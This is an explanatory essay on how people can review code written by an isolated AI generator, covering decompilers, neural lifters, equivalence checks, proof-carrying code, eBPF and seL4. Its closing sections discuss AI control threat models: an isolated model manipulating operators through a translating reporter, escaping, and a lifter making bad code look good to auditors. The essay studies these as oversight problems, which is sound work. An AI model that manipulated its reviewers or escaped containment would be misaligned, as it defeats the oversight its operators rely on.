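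After sorting, AlphaDev wrote a routine that decodes integers in Protocol Buffers, Google's format for storing and sending data. The routine was about three times as fast as the human version on single values, but its correctness tests were no longer exhaustive. The reward for correctness relied on 80 example inputs, which covered common uses but could not rule out a mistake on an unusual input.

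Language models also have trouble with longer programs. More than half of IRIS-14B's translations failed to compile when the original program had over 50 lines. Programs with many loops or deeply nested code caused similar difficulty. LLM Compiler can process only about 16,000 tokens at a time, and 67% of the files in its main set of test programs were too long when formatted for the task of choosing compiler passes. The developers split those files into separate functions, but 18% of those functions were still too long.

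But a short program can still be hard to review. The faulty version of `may_withdraw` has only seven assembly instructions, yet a reviewer can't see the fault without a specification. Exhaustive testing wouldn't help either. The correct version adds two of its inputs, so testing every relative order of the inputs isn't enough, and four non-negative 32-bit numbers have about 2 × 10³⁷ combinations. Testers would also need to know the bank's rule to judge the results, whereas everyone involved with AlphaDev knew what sorting meant.

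libc++ had functions for sorting three, four and five numbers long before AlphaDev, so people had already settled where each piece began and what it had to do. Developers could try to divide a large program into pieces as small and well defined as these. They already do this, and it is much of what makes big programs manageable. But a generator that wrote a whole program in IR would also determine how the program was divided, and reviewers would have to find every hidden condition like B ≤ C between pieces without the help of comments.

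## Lifting low-level code back into readable source, and how far the result can be trusted

The libc++ reviewers could read AlphaDev's routines because engineers at DeepMind had rewritten them in C++ by hand. A generator that wrote whole programs would need a faster method, such as the decompilers that security analysts use to turn compiled programs back into something like C. Researchers have worked on decompilers since the 1960s and have also trained neural networks for the job since 2018, according to *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*, a survey of 66 studies by Abusabha and Hwang (2026).

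Premise 5 assumes that lifting restores human conventions. Decompilers restore loops and expressions fairly well, but a compiled program without symbols contains no variable names, so any meaningful names in the lifted version are guesses.

### How a rule-based decompiler works

Suppose a decompiler such as Hex-Rays or Ghidra receives the seven assembly instructions of the faulty `may_withdraw`, somewhere inside a stripped program. It works roughly as follows, although real tools often go back and revise earlier steps:

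1. It turns the program's bytes into instructions and works out where each function begins and ends. If another part of the program calls an address, a function probably starts there. Data mixed in with the code can mislead it, and so can jumps whose destination the program calculates while running.
2. It translates the instructions into its own intermediate representation, so that the later steps don't depend on the type of processor.
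3. It traces how values move. From this it infers the four parameters and turns each `cmp` and the `setle` after it into one comparison.
4. It infers types. The registers are 32 bits wide and the comparisons are signed, which suggests four `int` values.
5. It rebuilds the control flow, turning jumps into loops and `if` statements. `may_withdraw` has no jumps, so there is nothing to do here.
6. It prints C, with placeholders for the names it doesn't have.

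The output might look like this:

```c
int sub_401000(int a1, int a2, int a3, int a4)
{
    return (a2 <= a1) & (a3 <= a4);
}
```

The digits in the function's name come from its address. A reviewer can read this code far more easily than assembly, but can't spot the missing addition any more easily than in the renamed C.

The programmer wrote `&&`, but this listing has `&`. Both give the same answer here, and the binary doesn't record which one the programmer used. *DIRE* (Lacomis, Yin et al., 2019) gives a similar example of a `for` loop and a `while` loop that compile to identical assembly. A decompiler has to choose one form, and normally uses the one its designers consider more natural. So even the structure of lifted code comes partly from the decompiler's conventions.

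If the generator wrote compiler IR instead of machine code, lifting would be easier, because IR already marks the functions and basic types.

### Where the rules run out

Loops and conditions are harder to recover in larger functions, because some combinations of jumps fit no standard loop or `if`. Abusabha and Hwang describe how the Phoenix decompiler sets those jumps aside, structures the rest of the code, and then prints the jumps as `goto`, `break` or `continue`. Other tools aim to remove more `goto` statements, which sometimes results in duplicated code or deep nesting. SAILR, a more recent method, looks for jumps that the compiler's optimisations introduced and undoes those optimisations.

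Decompilers also keep lists of compiler tricks, so they can recognise the multiplication and shift that replace a division by 100 and print the division instead. These methods work because a known compiler produced the code from source that a person wrote. A generator that writes assembly directly might use tricks that no compiler uses, and AlphaDev's swap move would not have been on any list.

Types can also be ambiguous. *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (Chen, Lacomis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a function with an array of three characters followed by an integer. The compiler leaves one unused byte between them so that the integer starts at a convenient address. A decompiler can't tell whether the array has three characters and is followed by a gap, or has four characters, the last of which the program never uses. The difference matters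 to a reviewer checking for writes past the end of the array, because a write to the fourth byte is out of bounds only if the array has three characters.

Rule-based decompilers also make plain mistakes. *D-Helix* (2024), which presents a framework for testing them, says that they involve hundreds of heuristic rules and that developers have largely ignored correctness while trying to make the output more readable. In *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues*, Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues (2024) compared four decompilers and classified the various kinds of defects that remained even after they set aside missing names and types.

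Some researchers have prioritized faithfulness. FoxDec, one of the systems in Abusabha and Hwang's survey, uses the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to verify the control flow it recovers, and it produces C code that can be recompiled. When it can't determine an exact type, it lets the code treat the same bytes as different types at different points. This preserves the program's behavior, but readers have to keep track of the bytes.

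### Learning names from human code

Rule-based tools supply a few names. If a program passes two variables to the library function `strcpy`, which copies text, a decompiler can call them source and destination. These names are often vague. In an example from *Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models for Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary* (2023), a decompiler chose `n` for a variable whose original name showed that it held the length of an internet packet's header.

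DIRE was an early attempt to improve the variable names in decompiled code with a neural network. Programmers tend to use the same names in similar situations, so a model that has seen enough code can guess what a person would have called a variable. To get training examples, Lacomis and colleagues compiled C projects from GitHub with debug information, which preserves the names, and decompiled them. They then stripped the debug information from the same programs and decompiled them again. The second version sometimes had a different structure, so they matched variables between the two versions by the addresses of the instructions that used them.

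DIRE suggested the original name for 74.3% of variables. The figure was 85.5% in functions whose exact text also appeared in the training data, mostly because many programs include the same libraries, and 35.3% in the rest. Some of the wrong guesses matter, but exact matching is a strict test that also counts `length` as wrong when the programmer wrote `len`.

One function in DIRE's tests opens a file. If its third parameter is zero, it opens the file normally. Otherwise it creates the file with the permission number 384, which on Unix means that only the owner can read or write it. The programmer named this parameter `is_private`, and DIRE suggested `create`. The suggestion makes some sense because the function does create a file in that case, but a reviewer who relied on it could miss that the parameter controls who may read the file.

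DIRTY (Chen and colleagues, 2021) predicts types as well as names, choosing from 48,888 types found in open-source C code. It matched the programmer's names 66.4% of the time and types 75.8% of the time. But this kind of prediction may not need much understanding of the program. Green and colleagues compared the few symbols on either side of each variable with their training data and used the name or type from the closest match. On functions absent from the training data, this method recovered the original name 56.2% of the time and the original type 66.4% of the time, better than DIRTY did on such functions.

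### Models that write the whole function

Newer systems, called neural decompilers, read assembly or the output of an ordinary decompiler and write a complete function, rather than only names, in the style of human source code. The result is easier to read, but the model may change what the function does. *DecompileBench* (2025) reports that reverse engineers doubt whether such output preserves the behaviour they need to analyse, even when it looks coherent.

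Evaluations therefore need more than one score. *CODEFUSE-DeBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rates decompilers separately on whether people can read the code, whether it recompiles and whether it works. *Idioms* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2025) trains five small models as neural decompilers and evaluates them on several measures. One is the share of functions that pass a set of tests. A stricter one is whether the decompiled function performs the same operations as the original source, with the same dependencies between them.

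They used two collections of functions. ExeBench has tests but almost no user-defined types, which programmers create to group related values, such as the parts of a date. RealType has no tests, but more than half of its functions use such types, as ordinary C code often does. The results for one model with 7 billion parameters were:

| Measure | ExeBench, 2.4 million training functions | ExeBench, 154,000 training functions | RealType, 154,000 training functions |
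|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 54% | 47% | No tests available |
| Same operations and dependencies | 34% | 31% | 18% |
| Same operations and dependencies, with matching types | 24% | 22% | 8% |
| Variable names identical to the original | 21% | 18% | 19% |
| Variable types identical to the original | 58% | 53% | 38% |

The test pass rate tends to overstate how often the model preserved behaviour, because tests can miss errors. The strictest measure tends to understate it, because a correct function can have a different structure from the original. The real figure on ExeBench is probably between 24% and 54%. RealType was much harder, even though its functions were about as long. All the programs were compiled without optimisation, which makes them easier to lift than most released software.

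The models in *Idioms* are tiny by current standards, so today's best systems may do far better. Developers can also let a model correct its own mistakes. Abusabha and Hwang describe DecLLM, which shows a language model the compiler errors and the results of running its code, then asks it to make repairs.

The name scores are also much lower than DIRE's or DIRTY's, probably in part because Dramko and colleagues kept each software project entirely in either the training data or the test data. They cite a finding that splitting projects between the two inflates name scores by 200–300%, because a model can memorise a project's vocabulary. A reviewer of newly generated code faces the harder case, where the lifter wasn't trained on any code from the same project.

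### Code that never had a human source

A lifter recovers details that the low-level program determines, and supplies its own where several would fit. In `may_withdraw`, it can recover the two comparisons and which parameters they use, but it would have to supply the name `daily_limit`.

Information the model adds to what is in the binary can still be correct. One function in *Idioms* stores six numbers, subtracting 1900 from the first. The model named the function `set_date` and correctly identified the numbers as `year`, `month`, `day`, `hour`, `min` and `sec`. The binary didn't identify them, but C programs commonly count years from 1900, and the model had evidently learned what such code is usually for.

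This guess worked because a person had written the function in a common way. All these systems were trained on compiled human programs paired with their sources, and a generator's code may not resemble those programs. DIRE's accuracy fell by more than half even on human-written functions it hadn't seen in training. A generator trained on canonicalized human code might still write functions with familiar structures, and a learned lifter could then name many of them sensibly. It would find fewer familiar structures in code like AlphaDev's, which was produced without human examples.

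Researchers would also find it harder to measure the lifter's accuracy, because there are no original names to compare its guesses with if no programmer named the variables. They would instead have to test whether the guessed names helped people understand the code.

### Whether predicted names help readers

The evidence from such tests is discouraging so far. In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (2025), Yang, Grandel and colleagues recruited 40 people with reverse-engineering experience, including 30 students and 9 professionals. Each participant read four short decompiled functions from well-known open-source projects and answered two questions about each. Participants saw each function either as plain Hex-Rays output or as the same output with names and types from DIRTY, assigned at random.

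Participants preferred DIRTY's names, but its annotations made no significant difference to how many questions they answered correctly or how long they took. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The annotations could have changed the odds of a correct answer by anything from a cut of about 40% to an increase of about 45%.

The most worrying result involved a function that visits every node of a tree. Its parameters include the function to call at each node and extra information to pass along. DIRTY produced sensible labels for these two but swapped them. Almost everyone with the plain output matched the parameters to their purposes correctly, while nearly half of those with DIRTY's labels got them wrong. One misled participant explained that "the main giveaway is the naming". Those who answered correctly had mostly looked at how the code used each parameter.

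Across all the functions, people who answered incorrectly rated DIRTY's types as more helpful than people who answered correctly did. Yang and colleagues also found that the usual scores for similarity between predicted and original names did not indicate how well people understood the code. A lifter could therefore improve on those scores without helping a reviewer.

DIRTY is an old system, and users can't ask it questions. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied people who could consult a language model while they worked. In the study, 24 novices and 24 experts each analysed two programs of about 450 lines, one with the model and one without. Participants could ask the model to summarise functions, suggest names or look for security weaknesses, but they could not run the programs. To solve each task, they had to find weaknesses that would let them read a secret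 file, so the work was closer to a security review than the tasks in most comprehension experiments are. Two researchers marked the participants' written explanations out of 8.

Novices using a model earned about 98% more marks per minute, roughly matching the experts' rate. Experts did not improve significantly. The models sometimes reported weaknesses that didn't exist, which set some experts back.

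Participants who wrote more of their own names, types and comments into the code tended to understand it better. Names, types and comments that the model inserted directly showed no such relationship. This doesn't prove that handwritten names are better, because understanding a function may also help people write good names for it. But it suggests that working out names is part of how people understand code, and an automatic lifter does that part for them.

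The models correctly named functions that implement standard algorithms, such as Base64 encoding, 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. (Basque and colleagues call this difference significant but print a p-value of 0.4, presumably a misprint.) On the other functions, the models scored 57% and people 65%, which was not a significant difference. A bank's withdrawal rule falls into this second group. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current ones might name unfamiliar functions much better.

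### Checking that the lifted code behaves the same

A team that doesn't trust a lifter can compare its output with the original. An equivalence check does this for every input at once. For `may_withdraw`, a checker would treat the four inputs as unknowns and derive a formula for the result of each version. It would then ask a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, to find inputs a, b, c and d for which

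lifted(a, b, c, d) ≠ original(a, b, c, d).

If the solver proves that no such inputs exist, the two versions agree on all 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations of four 32-bit numbers.

Such a check can catch errors that most readers would miss. In the correct version of `may_withdraw`, the assembly wraps around on overflow, but the natural C translation, `a3 + a2 <= a4`, leaves the result undefined. The lifted function therefore isn't equivalent for very large withdrawals. A faithful version has to request the wrap explicitly:

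```c
return a2 <= a1 && (int)((unsigned)a3 + (unsigned)a2) <= a4;
```

This is uglier, but it tells the reviewer what the program really does with a huge number.

Larger programs are harder to check because a loop may run any number of times, and the checker must also account for memory and calls to other software. Since no method works for every program, Dramko and colleagues relied on approximations. *DecompileBench* also lists the failure of symbolic execution, which represents a program's behavior as formulas, among the limitations of existing evaluations.

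A simpler approach is to compile the lifted source and compare the result with the original, byte for byte. Abusabha and Hwang describe Decompetition, a system in which people edit decompiled code until its compiled output matches the original. The round-trip test for Meta's LLM Compiler worked on the same principle. A match is very strong evidence that the lifted source is correct, but it is only possible if some source code compiles to exactly those bytes. Assembly that a generator produced directly may have no such source, in which case even a perfect translation would fail the test.

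### Why no such check can verify a name

Here are two possible translations of the faulty `may_withdraw`:

```c
int withdrawal_ok(int balance, int amount,
                  int total_after, int daily_limit)
{
    return amount <= balance && total_after <= daily_limit;
}

int parcel_fits(int locker_width, int parcel_width,
                int parcel_height, int locker_height)
{
    return parcel_width <= locker_width
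        && parcel_height <= locker_height;
}
```

Both translations are exactly equivalent to the assembly. An equivalence check compares only behaviour, and Green and colleagues note that names have "no direct bearing on the execution of the program", so the check must accept both translations or reject both. The parcel version is obviously wrong to anyone who knows that the program belongs to a bank. `withdrawal_ok` is more dangerous because the name `total_after` hides the missing addition.

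The same applies to comments, which the compiler discards before it generates any code. So a lifted program can be proven faithful to the low-level code and still mislead readers about its purpose. Experiments with human readers suggest that meaningful names help most with finding code that doesn't do what its author intended, but a lifter cannot prove that the names it supplies are right.

Some names and comments can be checked. According to a comment in libc++, AlphaDev's swap move requires two of the three numbers to be in order already. A tool could express this as a condition and test whether every caller meets it. A reviewer who doubted the name `total_after` could look at what the callers pass in. But the numbers eventually come from a database or a keyboard, and their meaning depends on facts outside the program. A comment that states the bank's rule can only be checked against the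 rule itself, so someone must have written the rule down.

A check can confirm only part of a recovered type. For example, it can show that a lifter has put the parts of a date in the right places in memory, but not that the second number is a month.

### Choosing between lifters

| Lifter | Readability | Faithfulness | Reliance on human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based decompiler | Familiar loops and expressions, but few useful names | Makes mistakes, though developers can trace them to rules and verify some steps | People write the rules; no training on human code |
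| Learned system that adds names and types | More familiar words, some of them wrong | New names leave the operations alone, but can mislead | Trained on names and types from human programs |
| Learned system that rewrites functions | Closest to ordinary source code | Can change behaviour, so every function needs checking | Trained on whole human programs |
| Human expert | Good, once the expert has understood the code | Depends on skill and time; people also make mistakes | Draws on a lifetime of human experience |

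Premise 5 fits some of these lifters better than others. A rule-based decompiler restores human conventions of structure but leaves out most of the vocabulary, while a learned system restores both because it learned them from human programmers.

An expert can ask colleagues what a program is supposed to do and can leave a variable unnamed when the evidence is poor. But in the experiment by Basque and colleagues, experts took a little over an hour per program with or without a model, and those without one averaged 4.8 marks out of 8. A generator could presumably write 450 lines in a few minutes.

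Combining tools probably makes more sense than relying on any single lifter. A rule-based decompiler could produce the structure, an equivalence checker could compare it with the original, and a learned system could then suggest names without changing the operations. Types still need care, because a wrong type changes how the code looks. In another function from the study by Yang and colleagues, DIRTY's choice of type made the code appear to read a field called `size` when it actually read a pointer to an array. People who saw that version took about three and a half minutes longer to answer one of the questions correctly.

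The reviewer should also be able to tell which names are guesses. A tool could show them in a different colour and let the reviewer switch back to `a1` and `a2`, which would encourage the habit that protected people from DIRTY's swapped labels. It could also show the evidence for each name. For instance, the name `filename` is better supported for a variable that the program passes to a file-opening function than for one that only resembles variables in other people's code.

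## Reviewing a specification or a proof instead of the code

Checking whether a name like `total_after` is right requires the bank's rule, so somebody has to write that rule down. Reviewers could then read the rule and have a computer check the low-level code against it. Nobody would need to lift the code back into readable source, so premise 4, that oversight needs lifting, would be false for that program.

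People would then review a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and would have to trust the checker that compares the code with it. Engineers have built several such systems, though most enforce much simpler requirements than a bank's rules.

### A specification for `may_withdraw`

Call the function's four inputs a, b, c and d, in the order it receives them. A specification could be this short:

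> For all whole numbers a, b, c and d from 0 to 2,147,483,647, the function returns 1 if b ≤ a and c + b ≤ d, and returns 0 otherwise. Here c + b means the true sum, however large it is.

The checker asks a solver for inputs on which the function and the specification disagree. The faulty function returns 1 whenever b ≤ a and c ≤ d, so the solver needs numbers with

b ≤ a, c ≤ d and c + b > d.

One answer is a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 and d = 0, which means that a customer with one pound in the account and a daily limit of zero can withdraw the pound. A reviewer can see from this example that the function ignores the new withdrawal, without reading the assembly.

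The version with the addition fails as well, because of the overflow that a very large balance and withdrawal can cause. A version that passes avoids the addition:

```c
return amount <= balance
    && taken_today <= daily_limit
    && amount <= daily_limit - taken_today;
```

The subtraction can't overflow, because C performs it only after establishing that `taken_today` is no larger than `daily_limit`. The check would give the same result if a generator wrote this version as stripped assembly, with no names. Checking against the specification therefore reveals both the missing addition and the overflow in either form.

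### What the inputs stand for

On its own, the formula is as uninformative as the renamed C. Someone at the bank has to say what the letters mean:

| Input | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | The account balance, in whole pounds |
| b | The amount the customer is now requesting |
| c | The total the customer has already taken today, not counting this request |
| d | The customer's daily limit |

The entry for c determines which version of the function is right. If the calling program supplied a total that already included the request, the "faulty" function would be correct, and a function that met the specification would count the request twice. A proof about the function can't establish which version is right, because the number comes from the bank's records. A person who knows those records has to state what the number means, and someone has to check that the calling program supplies that number.

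The generator can work from the formula alone, while the bank's staff keep the table and use it to review the formula. Reviewers still depend on words like "already taken today", as premise 1 would predict, but those words are in a document that people wrote, not in the generator's output.

### Code that arrives with a proof

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes proof-carrying code, a way for applications to safely run their own machine code inside an operating system's kernel, the central part that controls the rest. A mistake there can crash the whole machine. The kernel's designers therefore publish a safety policy, and anyone who supplies code must attach a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The kernel checks the proof once and then runs the code at full speed.

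In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word. A user's code may read its own entry, but may change the data word only if the tag isn't zero. Suppose the code loads the tag, skips to the end if it is zero, and otherwise writes to the data word. The kernel's checking software goes backwards through the instructions and collects the conditions under which each one is safe. The result is roughly

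the tag is readable, and if tag ≠ 0 then the data word is writable.

This follows directly from the policy, so the proof is short. If the programmer had forgotten to test the tag, the formula would be that the data word is writable regardless of the tag, and it would have no valid proof.

The kernel derives this formula from the code it receives, so a supplier can't attach a proof about a different program. Tampering with the code either invalidates the proof or produces code that still obeys the policy.

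Necula and Lee tested the idea on four packet filters, small routines that select which network packets an application receives. They wrote each filter by hand in 8 to 47 assembly instructions. Checking each proof took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds, and the proof checker was about five pages of C. The filters ran about ten times as fast as equivalent filters in the Berkeley Packet Filter system, which interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs.

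The policy for these filters restricted which memory they could read and write and allowed only forward jumps, so every filter would finish. It placed no condition on the result a filter returned. A filter meant to accept all internet packets could reject every one and still pass. Both versions of `may_withdraw` would pass too, since they touch no memory and never jump backwards.

A stricter policy can catch more. *Prototyping Proof Carrying Code*, by Wildmoser, Nipkow and colleagues, has an example close to the bank's function. A smart card holds electronic money, and before adding a credit to the balance, a routine checks that the total would stay below a maximum. The check can overflow, and the card could then lose money instead of gaining it. The paper's policy requires every arithmetic result to stay in range, which rules out that flaw. The annotations in the corrected program also state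 when the routine must cancel the credit, so they specify part of the routine's purpose as well as its safety.

### What the receiver has to trust

The receiver doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the code or the proof, but does have to trust the checker and the rules of logic it uses, both of which can be wrong. Special J, a Java compiler that produced proof-carrying code, relied on a faulty axiom that went undetected for more than three years. League calls it a major security hole and shows how a program could exploit it. The program runs one object's method on an object of a different type, so the method can treat an ordinary integer as the address of an array and write to memory there.

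Users of Special J had to trust about 36,000 lines of code. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) set out to build the smallest useful checker they could, and reduced the trusted code to under 2,700 lines. A determined reviewer could read all of that, and would need to do so only once, because the same checker works for every program the generator writes for a given processor.

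Most of those lines, 1,865 of them, are the specification rather than the proof checker itself. About 1,000 of these describe what the processor's instructions do, and only 105 define safety. Appel and colleagues warn that an accurate checker "does no good if it checks the wrong theorem", so people have to read these definitions as carefully as the checker. The specification requires only that a program never execute an illegal instruction or use memory outside its allotted range.

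Proofs are also much harder to produce than to check. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula doubted that proving programs safe after they are written would scale to realistic ones. He preferred compilers that would build the proof while translating the program from a source language that already ruled out many errors. A generator that writes assembly directly has no such source, so it would have to supply the proof itself, including a statement of what stays true on every iteration of each loop. It could make the proof easier by adding extra safety checks to the code, as Necula suggested human producers might.

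### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux routinely uses an automatic checker of this kind. Programs can load small pieces of bytecode, called eBPF programs, into the kernel to filter network traffic or monitor the system. eBPF grew out of the Berkeley filters that Necula and Lee used for comparison. Before the kernel runs an eBPF program, its verifier accepts or rejects the bytecode without anyone having to read it.

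The verifier doesn't need a proof from the supplier. It follows the paths the program could take and tracks what each register might contain, such as a pointer to a packet or a number between 0 and 63. If some path might read outside the packet, the verifier rejects the program. A programmer who wants to read the twentieth byte therefore has to include a test that the packet is long enough.

The verifier also has to establish that the program will finish. It processes at most a million instructions across all paths and rejects programs that would need more. Because it only approximates what a program can do, it sometimes rejects safe programs, and their programmers have to rewrite them in a form it can verify.

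The verifier again guarantees only safety, so it accepts an eBPF program that drops the wrong packets. It is also large and complicated, and mistakes in how it calculates the possible range of a number have let attackers load code that reads and writes kernel memory. Its record shows that automatic checking can work on a very large scale without human readers, but also that a bug in the checker can put every machine that relies on it at risk.

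### Proving that a kernel's machine code matches its source

The proofs about seL4, a small operating-system kernel, cover what the code is meant to do as well as its safety. Researchers had already proved that its C code, about 9,500 lines, does what an abstract specification says. That proof was more than 200,000 lines long. But the compiler might have introduced a mistake when it translated the C into machine code. In 2013, *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, by Sewell, Myreen and Klein, extended the proof to the 11,736 instructions that the compiler produced.

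Their method works in four steps:

1. A tool converts the C program into simple graphs made of assignments, conditions and function calls.
2. A special decompiler turns the machine code into mathematical functions. It uses a detailed model of the ARM processor and proves each time that its translation agrees with that model.
3. A tool converts those functions into the same kind of graph.
4. Solvers look for inputs on which the machine code could do something the C code doesn't allow. If they prove that there are none, the machine code matches.

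For loops, the tool also looks for a point in the compiled loop that corresponds to a point in the C loop, then proves by induction that the correspondence holds as the loops run.

| | Optimisation level 1 | Optimisation level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of functions to compare | 260 | 225 |
| Proved to match | 234 | 145 |
| Proof attempt failed | 0 | 18 |
| Left out | 26 | 62 |
| Time taken by the proofs | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

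The first column includes every function that the earlier proof about the C code covered. Most of the 26 functions left out operate the hardware directly, and the earlier proof had omitted them too. In most of the 18 failures at level 2, the compiler had reorganised a loop so much that the tool found no corresponding points, so the failures are not a count of compiler mistakes. Staying at level 1 makes the kernel 15–20% slower, depending on the operation.

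Sewell and colleagues found no compiler bugs, but found small mismatches between the compiler's interpretation of C and the one in the proofs. Their result still relies on the processor model, assumptions about the initial contents of memory, and about 600 lines of unverified assembly. They also had to change the kernel's source slightly to suit the tools.

The second step is a kind of lifting, but *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story* (Spinale, 2025) shows how little the result resembles source code. An instruction that adds 8 to a register becomes a node reading `r3 := r2 + 8`. A solver can work with this because it doesn't need names like `daily_limit`. seL4 supports premise 4 if the premise means only that a tool must translate the machine code into another form. But the rest of the argument requires the premise to mean that people must read the translation, and seL4 is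 a counterexample to that.

seL4 is an unusually favourable case because people wrote its C code and a compiler preserved much of that code's structure. If a generator wrote the assembly from scratch, somebody would have to prove directly that it met the abstract specification, with no C loops to match against the loops in the assembly. The failures at optimisation level 2 suggest that even moderate restructuring causes trouble.

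The proofs also need maintenance, because they have to change whenever the code does. Andronick (2022), in *The seL4 Verification Journey*, puts them at more than a million lines, covering more properties and more types of processor than before. Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness* reports that researchers have since built a version of the binary tools for 64-bit RISC-V processors. But in September 2025 Spinale had not finished rewriting the comparison tool, and he listed catching up with changes to seL4 and the GCC compiler as work still to do.

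### Behaviour that the specification doesn't mention

Reviewers also need to know that the code does nothing it shouldn't, but the specification of `may_withdraw` covers only the value it returns. A version that always returned the right answer but also copied the customer's balance to a hidden file would meet the specification.

A proof can rule this out. The seL4 comparison requires the machine code to leave memory exactly as the C code would, so an extra write would make the proof fail. For `may_withdraw`, the bank could add a safety policy, like the ones for packet filters, that forbids the function to write to memory or call other software. A reviewer would then have a formula for the result and a short list of permitted actions. This is harder for a program that needs to write files and use the network, because the policy must specify which data may go where. Such proofs also don't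 cover how long the code takes to run, which can sometimes reveal secret data.

DO-178C is the standard that regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration accept as a basis for approving aircraft software. Developers have to trace each requirement to the source code that implements it, and trace the code back to a requirement, which helps to expose code that serves no stated purpose. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, they also have to consider the object code, which is the machine code that the compiler produces. If the compiler adds instructions that they can't trace directly to the source, such as an automatic check on array positions, they have to verify those instructions separately.

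This traceability rule is less formal than the seL4 proof and relies largely on people reading and testing, but it shows that at least one industry's regulators want an explicit link from the running code back to what people asked for. A generator that wrote assembly would remove the usual middle step. The assembly could count as source code under the standard, but somebody would have to review it against the requirements, which is the difficulty the specification was supposed to avoid.

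### Specifications that are wrong or too narrow

A specification can also be precise and still fail to express what people want. Suppose an account has a daily limit of 500, of which 450 is used, and two cardholders each request 50 at the same moment. Both cash machines call `may_withdraw` with c = 450. Both calls correctly return 1, and the day's withdrawals reach 550. The function meets its specification, but the specification describes a single call, while the bank's rule covers the whole system, including what happens between reading the total and handing over the money.

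In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) accepts this point and builds a research programme on it for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. He argues that tests can reveal a danger but give little confidence about situations nobody tried, and that a specification of inputs and outputs can't express physical safety. He therefore wants a mathematical model of the part of the world where an AI system will operate, with safety requirements stated in terms of it. For the bank, such a model would include two cash machines acting at once.

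In his plan, AI systems would help experts write the model and the requirements, then search for a proof that the system is unlikely to break those requirements. A formally verified proof checker would examine the proof. Teams of people would audit the models, so the modelling language has to be understandable to people as well as suitable for proofs. As with `may_withdraw`, but on a much larger scale, people read the statement of what should happen and a machine checks whether it does.

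Dalrymple acknowledges that many people consider this kind of guarantee impossible or too slow to be worth having. His document sets out aims, such as a demonstration in one narrow area like balancing an electricity grid, but it isn't evidence that they are achievable. All of its AI components build on ordinary pretrained models, so it isn't a plan for isolation either.

Using AI to find proofs is attractive because a sound checker rejects bad proofs, so nobody has to trust the AI. The seL4 tools already separate searching from checking. They run an untrusted search for matching loops, then check what it finds. A language model could take over the search, and a generator could submit a proof with each program. None of these older systems shows how often current models would succeed with programs of realistic size. Even a high success rate would not show that the specification was right. If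 an AI wrote both the program and the specification, it could make the same mistake in both, so people would have to read the specification as carefully as they would otherwise have read the code.

The greatest practical difficulty is that most software has no precise specification. The cash machine's menus have to be clear and its messages polite, but nobody has a formula for either. Even where a formula is possible, developers often discover the requirements by writing a version and watching people use it. Small components with a settled purpose, such as sorting routines, packet filters and the withdrawal check, are good candidates for proof. Reviewers would still have to read the code for much of the rest of a banking program, and if a generator had written it without names or comments, somebody would first have to lift it into readable code.

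## Whether lifting for reviewers undoes the model's isolation

Using a lifter brings words like `daily_limit` back into a process meant to keep them out. Whether this undoes part of the isolation, as stated in premise 6, depends on where the words go after the lifter produces them.

### An isolated generator and an isolated system

Isolation can mean that the generator has learned nothing about humans or, in a much stronger sense, that no part of the system contains a model of humans.

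Suppose the generator writes `may_withdraw` in compiler IR, a separate lifter translates it into C, and a reviewer reads the C and decides whether the bank will run the program. Nothing goes back to the generator, so its parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned) do not change. The generator is as isolated as before, which makes premise 6 false for this arrangement.

The claim that the whole system lacks knowledge of people depends on the lifter. A lifter trained on human programs brings in some of that knowledge, so the claim fails. The claim mostly holds with a rule-based decompiler, which has learned nothing about people from data.

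How much the lifter's knowledge of people matters depends on why the developers wanted isolation. Kumar and Garrabrant worried about audits of a system that can shape its output to suit the auditor. Here the generator, which designs the program, still knows nothing about the auditor. But the lifter could spoil the audit by making bad code look good, particularly if its developers trained it on readers' ratings. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, people preferred names that did not help them understand the code.

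The worry about manipulation also shifts to the lifter, and it grows with the lifter's abilities. A small model that only suggests variable names could do little harm on purpose. A frontier language model used as a lifter would understand both programs and people, and the developers would need a good reason not to let it write the code itself. One possible reason is that an equivalence check can compare a translation with its original, whereas a new program has no original.

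### A scientist that works in Sumerian

The closest published design is in *The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus*, which Alexandre Variengien and his co-authors posted in January 2024. The paper imagines a company that wants an AI system to design medicines but to influence nothing else. The company translates a large collection of scientific writing into Sumerian, a language that died out about 4,000 years ago, and trains one model, the scientist, only on that. A less capable model, the reporter, translates the scientist's output into English if it concerns medical research and refuses to translate anything else. Operators communicate with the scientist only through the reporter.

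Variengien and his co-authors claim that the scientist can't manipulate its operators directly, because it would have to trick the reporter into passing on something that then tricks them. They also claim that if it escaped, it would find it harder to manipulate people online and would leave traces, since Sumerian looks suspicious on the internet outside the study of ancient texts. They think an AI company could build such a system with substantial engineering effort, although their evidence is a small model that translates in the opposite direction, from Sumerian into English. They do not vouch for this exact design and present it as one of several layers of protection.

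The reporter corresponds to the lifter, but the scientist is isolated only from modern languages. Medical research is about people, and a paper on pain relief contains as much information about them in Sumerian as in English. Canonicalized code contains much less information about people, but it is in a language that computers can readily use.

Both benefits are weaker for code because assembly can run on any processor of the right type without a reporter, and compiled programs are too common on the internet to look suspicious. In the discussion of *The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus*, one reader pointed out that a model could break into computers without knowing any human language, and another asked what the scheme would do about code and mathematical notation. A separate lifter doesn't reduce these risks, so developers would still have to contain the generator.

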